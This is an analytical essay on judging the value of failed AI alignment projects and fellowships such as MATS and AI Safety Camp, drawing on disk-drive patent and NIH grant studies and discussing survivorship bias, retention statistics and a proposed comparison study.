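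Optical Information Systems, a maker of flat-panel displays, shut down in 1999. Its former director of advanced technologies later told a trade magazine that other firms were still building on its inventions. He may well have been right, but he was not a neutral source, and one firm's legacy is little evidence of what usually happens. Hoetker and Agarwal looked for the usual pattern in the hard disk drive industry in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal* (2007).

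Hoetker and Agarwal followed 5,179 patents belonging to 57 firms, 40 of which left the industry between 1977 and 1997. Nineteen of the 40 were diversified companies that stopped making disk drives but carried on with other products. Their disk-drive patenting fell by 93%, so it is reasonable to treat their disk-drive work as closed. Hoetker and Agarwal left out firms that another company had bought. They also ignored firms' citations of their own patents, because a closed firm can't make any and counting them would have exaggerated the fall in citations.

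Each patent could provide evidence from both before and after its firm closed. If a firm applied for a patent in 1980 and closed in 1985, citations in the first five years counted as "before" and later ones as "after". Hoetker and Agarwal could then compare both groups with citations of surviving firms' patents at the same age.

Before the closures, other firms cited patents from firms that would later close about as often as patents from survivors. The only detectable difference was in the second year after application, when patents from firms that would later close received 0.74 citations on average, compared with 0.59 for survivors' patents. This suggests that poor technology was not why the firms closed.

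Patents were cited less after their owners closed. In each of the first eleven years after application, patents whose owners had already closed received 18–40% fewer citations than patents whose owners were still operating. The gap faded in later years.

Some of the raw gap could reflect differences between the firms or their inventions. Hoetker and Agarwal's full statistical model controlled for the firm, the year of application, the patent's age and several other features. With these controls, they estimated that closure reduced citations to an average patent by 0.05 a year, or 9%. This is a better estimate of the effect of closure than the raw gap, which is much larger. On either figure, most of the use continued.

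#### Why closure might make knowledge harder to use

Hoetker and Agarwal think a working firm serves as a template for others. Competitors can read its patents, but they also learn by watching which ideas it develops or drops, how it overcomes difficulties and what it finally sells. After the firm closes, they can still read the patents but can no longer watch anyone use them.

If that is right, closure should do the most harm to inventions that depended on knowledge inside the firm. Patents from older firms did lose more citations, as did patents that built heavily on the firm's own earlier work. Each additional inventor on a patent raised citations by 3.4% while the firm was active but lowered them by 1.6% after it closed.

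Hoetker and Agarwal suggest that much of what a large team knows lies in how its members work together, and a new employer rarely hires the whole team. This may explain the result even though a larger team puts more people who understand the invention on the job market, and engineers in this industry often moved between firms. The study's data could not separate what individuals knew from what the team or the firm knew.

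A project's knowledge may therefore be lost even when its staff find good jobs. This applies only to the project's own inventions, though. A former disk-drive engineer could do excellent work at a new firm without citing the old firm's patents, and this study would not record that work.

#### Other explanations for the fall

Fewer citations might not mean less use, because a firm may cite a competitor's patent partly to avoid a lawsuit, and a closed firm is less likely to sue. However, other companies often buy its patents and could enforce them. Citations also fell for the diversified companies, which still existed and could sue.

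Competitors may also have taken the closure as a sign that the firm's technology no longer mattered. Hoetker and Agarwal admit that this may explain part of the overall fall. But they argue that it can't explain why some patents lost more than others, since a closure should damage all of a firm's patents equally.

It might not damage them equally, however. Competitors could reasonably decide to abandon the inventions most closely tied to a failed firm's own products first. Hoetker and Agarwal reply that competitors would have found a narrow line of research unpromising even before the closure. But the closure gave them new information. The prediction that patents combining many technologies would lose more citations than others also failed in the main model. The template account is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

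Patent citations have weaknesses as a measure of use. US law requires applicants to list the earlier inventions they know about, which makes a citation more meaningful than many academic ones. But patent examiners also add citations, including to inventions the applicant had never heard of. In the full model, closure seemed to raise citations in the first few years after application. Hoetker and Agarwal attribute this to examiners, because the patent office took about two years to grant a patent and competitors could not have read it before then.

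Patents also omit unwritten skill. Hoetker and Agarwal suspect that a firm's closure harms this skill more than patented knowledge. They recommend that public funders require firms to write down what they know in case they fail. The same condition would make sense for grants to risky alignment projects and would cost little.

#### Why one firm's history would mislead

Someone who studied only the disk-drive maker Prairietek would be misled into thinking closure was almost harmless. The firm was in the business for only five years, but one of its patents received 106 citations in the eight years after it closed. That is about 13 a year, compared with about 0.55 a year from other firms for the average patent in the sample.

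Hoetker and Agarwal could make better comparisons because their data included surviving firms, ordinary patents and the years before each closure. But the firms they studied failed commercially, often with good technology, so their results are much better evidence about what happens when an organisation closes than about whether research that didn't work was worth doing.

### Scientists on either side of a funding line

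Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, examined more directly whether failure improves people. They used applications made between 1990 and 2005 for the R01, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grant that averaged $1.3 million over five years. Among scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, they compared 623 who narrowly missed a grant with 561 who narrowly won one.

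Comparing all winners with all losers would be unfair, because the winners probably had better ideas and better records to begin with. This difference almost disappears near the funding cutoff. Outside reviewers score the applications, and the NIH mostly funds those that score better than the cutoff. If the cutoff were 70 out of 100, applicants with 71 and 69 would be about equally good, and one slightly stricter reviewer could have changed which of them got funded.

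Wang, Jones and Wang checked that this held in practice. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ detectably on any characteristic the researchers measured. Scores also did not bunch just above the line, as they might have if applicants could fine-tune them. Because the NIH made some exceptions to the line, the researchers also ran an analysis that grouped applicants by which side of it their score fell on, regardless of whether they received the money.

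Near misses were more likely than winners to leave the NIH system. The share still active was 11.2% lower among near misses in the year after the decision and 11.8% lower in the seventh year. In the analysis based on scores, near misses had an estimated 12.6% extra chance of disappearing permanently within ten years. Researchers counted as active if they later applied for or received another NIH grant, so some who disappeared may have continued their research elsewhere.

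Among those who stayed, the near misses did better:

| Papers by scientists who stayed | Narrowly missed | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 5% most cited in their field and year (first five years) | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Average citations per paper (first five years) | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Average citations per paper (years six to ten) | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Reported a clinical trial (all ten years) | 4.8% | 3.2% |

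Both groups published about the same number of papers per person, although the near misses received $0.29 million less each from the NIH in the first five years. In the analysis based on scores, a near miss also improved later papers, but the results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.041 for highly cited papers and p = 0.046 for average citations).

#### Did the weaker scientists simply leave?

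If rejection drives out the weakest scientists, those who remain will look better on average even if nobody has improved. Wang, Jones and Wang tested this by removing winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed winners who had published many papers but very few highly cited ones, which raised the share of highly cited papers among the remaining winners. The near misses still had a higher share of highly cited papers and more citations per paper.

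This is a demanding test, because it assumes that the extra people who left were about as weak as they could have been. The result therefore makes it unlikely that departures explain the whole difference. For the number of highly cited papers per person, however, the near misses were still ahead after the removal, but no longer by a statistically significant margin.

It is harder to tell whether losing helped people or winning held them back. A winner might become complacent, or feel committed to the project in the application. Wang, Jones and Wang also looked at scientists who had won comfortably. These scientists had much better records than the near misses before the decision, but about the same results afterwards. The researchers took this as a sign that the near misses had improved. The comfortable winners had also received grants, though, so winning could have held them back too.

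The researchers also checked whether changes in behaviour explained the improvement. The near misses moved slightly towards fashionable topics, but neither this nor changes of collaborator, research direction or institution accounted for the difference. The researchers suggest that extra effort or determination may be responsible, but their data could not show this.

#### What the result means for a whole field

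Whether setbacks are good for a field depends as much on how many people leave as on how much the rest improve. Suppose that 80% of winners and 68% of near misses stayed, and that everyone who stayed published the same number of papers. With the success rates in the first row of the table, the near misses would produce only about 3% more highly cited papers than the winners if both groups started with the same number of people. If more people had left both groups and the gap were still 12 points, the near misses could easily have produced fewer.

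A rejected application is also very different from a failed project. The near-miss applicants lost a grant, but they did not spend two years on a method that didn't work, and many could have done the same research with other money. The study is good evidence that better work can follow a setback for reasons other than weaker colleagues leaving, but it can't show that working on a failed project has the same effect. Wang, Jones and Wang also say they can't tell how far their findings apply to applicants who missed the cutoff by more.

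### Comparison groups for alignment projects

Researchers could adapt the disk-drive design to datasets and software. They could count how often other groups used a team's dataset before and after the team broke up, and compare this with datasets of the same age from teams that continued. A few dozen projects might be enough. But alignment teams often break up because their method failed, as Redwood's adversarial training team did. Other researchers may lose interest for the same reason at about the same time, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the breakup from the effect of the method's failure.

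The funding-line design would suit fellowships and training programmes that score their applicants. A study would need roughly 200 people on each side of the line to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 68% still working in the field. Redwood's bootcamp had about 40 participants, so several programmes would have to combine their records. They would also need to keep the names and scores of rejected applicants and get permission to follow them.

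## How selection and survivorship distort a trace

Without comparison groups like those in the grant study, people judge failed alignment projects from the cases they happen to hear about and the records they happen to find, and neither is a fair sample. Most of the resulting errors make projects look more fruitful than they were, though some hide real benefits.

### The failures that people remember

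People are more likely to talk about a failed project if someone who worked on it later became well known than if everyone on the team went back to ordinary software jobs. This makes failed projects in general look more productive than they are.

Suppose each of a project's 12 staff has a 5% chance of later becoming prominent, whatever the project did. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Among ten useless projects of this size, between four and five will have a prominent alumnus on average. Someone looking for an inspiring story will almost certainly find one, since the chance that all ten have none is about one in 500.

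The 5% is invented, and the result depends on it:

| Each person's chance of prominence | Chance that a 12-person project has a prominent alumnus | Average number of such projects in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 46% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 72% | 7.2 |

The table also shows that one prominent alumnus is weak evidence that a project helped its staff. Suppose a checker thinks it equally likely that a project did nothing for its staff's chances of becoming prominent or doubled them from 5% to 10%. Learning that the project has at least one prominent alumnus should raise the checker's confidence in the doubling only from 50% to 61%.

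These figures treat the twelve careers as independent, but former colleagues recommend and hire each other, so prominent alumni probably cluster. If so, fewer projects would have any prominent alumni, but some would have several, and those projects would make even more persuasive anecdotes.

The remedy is to list projects from records made when they began, such as grant announcements, before finding out what their members went on to do. The list will then include the five or six projects with no famous alumni.

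People make the same mistake about companies. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argued that organisations learn from a biased sample of other organisations. The ones they can observe have survived when many others did not, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. As a result, people can believe that a risky practice improves performance when it does not.

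For example, suppose 100 cautious firms each earn $5 million a year, and 100 bold firms each stake everything on one product. Half of the bold firms earn $10 million, and the other half earn nothing and close. Both groups average $5 million per firm. But someone who visits only the firms still open will find the bold ones earning twice as much as the cautious ones, and will conclude that the bold strategy earns more on average.

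Advice about ambitious alignment research may have the same problem. A lab that spent its first two years on a very hard problem, failed and later became influential can explain what it learned, but when a lab fails the same way and closes, usually nobody is left to write the opposite account.

According to Stanford GSB (2004), Denrell also noticed that people call the same decision visionary if it went well and reckless if it didn't. A checker can guard against this by describing each project's decisions from documents written before the outcome.

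### Who joined and who left

Labs try to hire able people, who tend to do well afterwards, and this makes a project look better at training than it was. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has put its acceptance rate at about 15% and described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers. If rejected applicants were already that good, the later success of those accepted is poor evidence of what the programme taught them. A checker should compare participants with people who had achieved about as much beforehand but went elsewhere.

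Growth in the field also makes old projects look better at building capacity than they were. Redwood estimated that there were about 100 alignment researchers in 2021. Kidd has since estimated that the AI safety field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. The two estimates cover different kinds of work, but the increase is far too large for that to explain all of it. Someone who joined in 2021 and stayed now has more experience than most of the field, and new organisations need experienced people to lead their teams. So even a useless project from 2021 will probably have some alumni in senior posts. A fair comparison is between a project's alumni and people who entered the field by other routes in the same year.

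People who left the field are harder to find. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. But he could include only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who spent three months on AI safety and then went into banking has less reason to list the fellowship, so the true figure is probably lower. Clay also judged by eye what counted as working in AI safety, and he described the result as directional only. A checker should start from a project's own staff list and count everyone on it, including people who can't be found.

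### Why one retention rate settles little

Even a complete staff list may be too short to show much. Suppose 9 of a project's 12 staff (75%) are still in the field five years later, when the checker would have expected 60% of similar people to stay. The project's rate is 15 percentage points higher than expected.

The standard error measures how far a result typically differs from its expected value by chance. Here it is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 12, or about 14 points, so the project's apparent advantage is about one standard error. If the project had no effect at all, there would be about a 23% chance that nine or more people stayed.

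Bad results can also be due to chance. Five or fewer of the twelve would stay about 16% of the time by chance alone, so if only five had stayed, that would be weak evidence that the project drove people out.

A project would need about 43 staff for a 15-point difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. That assumes the checker knows the 60% exactly. If the 60% is estimated from a comparison group, each group needs about 75 people. Few alignment projects are that big, so researchers have to combine many projects to learn much from retention.

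### Who tells the story and who takes the credit

The people who write retrospectives usually worked on the project or ran it. They know things that outsiders can't, but they often have a reputation or a grant application to protect, and they choose whom to quote. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, for instance, presents testimonials from twelve of the more than 200 people the fellowship programme has supported. One of them credits ERA with "a big counterfactual impact". These chosen testimonials can't show whether the other 190 or so would agree.

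An insider's account is more trustworthy when the insider admits mistakes, as Ziegler did at Redwood and Soares did at MIRI. To correct the bias in other accounts, an outsider should ask the same questions of everyone who took part, including people who left early or unhappy, and decide which answers to publish.

Adding up the people credited to each project also overstates the total, because some people are credited to more than one. William Saunders, for example, could be credited to both OpenAI's debate project and Ought. Of the 647 people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up every fellowship's alumni would give a total of at least 786.

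Each claim may still be partly true, because a second fellowship can add something to the first. But a funder who adds the claims together counts the same person more than once. A checker should keep one record per person, listing every project in order, and count that person once in any total for the field. Dividing the credit equally between projects would also fix the total, but each project's share would be a guess.

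### Benefits that leave no record

Some errors make projects look worse than they were. Kidd says that training a researcher often requires an apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer" from a mentor. Someone who has run a failed experiment on human judges may notice on the first day of the next one that the judges have misunderstood their instructions. The later paper would describe the final instructions but not the bad ones she avoided.

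Abandoned ideas are even harder to trace. If a colleague from a failed project persuades a team not to repeat it, the team may save six months and publish nothing about the decision. Confidential work, such as MIRI's secret programme, can also help other research without appearing in anyone's references.

Finding no trace of a project's influence should count against it more if a useful project would probably have left one. Suppose that 60% of useful projects leave a convincing trace, and that 20% of useless ones appear to because of courtesy citations and coincidences. If a checker initially gives a project a 50% chance of having been useful and then finds nothing, that chance falls to about 33%. For a secret project, the figures might be 10% and 5%, and finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 49%.

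Interviews can recover some of the missing benefits, especially if the questions are about specific decisions. It is better to ask a later team what it considered and rejected, and why, without mentioning the project, because "What did you learn from that project?" invites a polite answer. If two members independently name the project, and an email from the time supports their account, the benefit is documented even though no citation would show it.

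We have no reason to expect the benefits a trace misses to cancel out the ones it exaggerates. For example, a project may have done nothing for a famous alumnus but saved someone else half a year of work without leaving a record.

### AI Safety Camp and MATS

Training programmes are easier to study than research projects because they have a complete list of participants. AI Safety Camp and MATS have both assessed their results, but neither assessment shows what participants would otherwise have done.

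AI Safety Camp teams people up to work on research projects. One edition had 130 participants on 26 projects. The organisers commissioned an impact assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, and reported a preliminary result while appealing for funds to keep the camp going. They put the cost of creating one new AI safety researcher at about $12,000 to $30,000.

That would be very cheap, but it depends on what "creating" means. Arb warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some who became more involved afterwards might have done so without it. Each additional researcher cost $24,000 to $60,000 if half of the new researchers would have entered the field anyway, and $60,000 to $150,000 if four in five would have. Hiring an outside assessor reduced the problem of insiders judging their own work, but the assessment still had no comparison group.

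In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers. 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. The true share doing alignment work was about 36% if none of those 85 were, and about 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news to report are usually more willing to answer surveys. MATS said it was separately looking up where each person had ended up, which is the right way to account for those who did not reply.

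Other figures for MATS cover different people at different times. MATS reported that 61% of participants in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months and 17% had not found employment. According to one recruitment notice for summer 2026, about 80% of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but another MATS announcement applies the 80% only to people who finished before 2025. These figures could all be correct, since finding a job takes time. But a programme that can choose which group and date to report after seeing the results can usually find a flattering figure.

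A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, doesn't settle the matter. Its unsigned write-up covers 123 respondents, gives no response rate and includes a warning that successful alumni were more likely to take part. It puts 94% of the latest cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, which is possible only if the categories overlap. According to the summary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials as the way MATS had helped them, but the write-up's table has skills at the top, with 32 mentions, followed by stronger CVs with 30.

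A better CV can help someone's career without adding to research capacity. It may win them a job that an equally good researcher would otherwise have got. That may save the employer time in choosing, but it doesn't make anyone better at research.

#### Asking people what would have happened

The 2024 survey asked alumni how MATS had affected their publications. In the responses MATS reported, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Alumni also said MATS had sped up publication, by more than six months for 10% and by one to six months for 14%, though these figures overlap with the 78%. Only 8% said MATS had made the work much better.

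The first figure is hard to use because it combines "possibly" with "probably". Someone who thinks there was a 20% chance that the paper depended on MATS could honestly choose "possibly". The question also concerns one particular publication, and without MATS the same person might have written a different paper that was just as good.

Even a better question would have the same problem, because alumni lived through only one version of events. They can remember what they were planning before they applied, but not which other offers would have come or how they would have responded. They also can't know who would have got their job if they hadn't applied. Only the employer might know that, perhaps by looking up the second-choice candidate. Many alumni are also grateful to their mentors or still work with them, which may bias their answers.

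MATS also asked whether the programme had made any outcomes worse, which few such surveys probably do. Many alumni said no. One thought that they "plausibly would have improved more as an Engineer" by staying in their previous job. This respondent made the right kind of comparison, naming a specific alternative and the skill it would have built, but it is still one person's guess.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have found another way into the field. Or they may have expected the programme to be very valuable. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from the survey answers, but they could by following equally motivated people who didn't get in.

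Kidd argues that MATS mainly speeds people up. Without it, he says, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. An evaluator could test this by finding out what rejected applicants did and how long they took to start alignment research.

### A study that could be done

A fairer study of failed projects would not need new experiments. It would need a plan made in advance and access to records that labs and funders probably already have:

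1. List every alignment project that received funding in a chosen period, such as 2018 to 2022, whatever became of it. Use the goals stated at the time to decide which ones failed.
2. Choose the outcomes and publish them before looking anyone up. Examples are whether each person was doing alignment research five years after the project began, how long they took to get their first such job afterwards, and whether other groups used their later work.
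3. Follow everyone, including contractors and engineers missing from the bylines. Have two people record the outcomes without knowing who was on which project, and report a range that allows for anyone they can't find.
4. Do exactly the same for a comparison group.

Comparing a project's staff with rejected applicants shows what happens to people who wanted to join and couldn't. Comparing them with people of similar experience whom other alignment teams hired that year shows what the project did for its staff relative to another project. The second comparison is usually more useful to a funder choosing between two teams, but it requires good records of everyone's earlier work.

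MATS has records that would allow the comparison with rejected applicants. Its summer 2026 programme had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). Those on the waiting list came close to getting in, so they are a much fairer comparison than all 2,000 or so who were turned away.

Selection also seems to have involved a good deal of chance. In three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them. MATS could check this only for people it admitted, and a test looks less informative when everyone in the sample has already done well on it, so the study should still adjust for application scores.

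If 75% of the people with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were in the field five years later, one cohort of this size would have roughly a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Two cohorts would have about an 80% chance. For research projects, ten teams the size of Redwood's author group would provide about 120 people, so the study is feasible if several labs cooperate.

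MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before, so some people on the waiting list will get in later. The study should keep them in the comparison group, because removing them would take out many of the most determined people. Keeping them makes the programme's effect look smaller than it was, but the researchers can report how many such people there were.

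Another limitation of a comparison near the cutoff is that it only shows what the programme did for people who barely got in. Most of the benefit may come from two or three exceptional people whom any selector would have admitted, and the waiting list has nobody like them. The best substitute is to match them with people who had equally strong records but joined other teams, and to measure how soon each group began producing useful research. Counting only who was still in the field after five years would miss the benefit of getting someone there two years sooner.

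Getting permission to follow past applicants would mean contacting them years later, and some would refuse or never reply. For new projects, a lab could ask for it on the application form.
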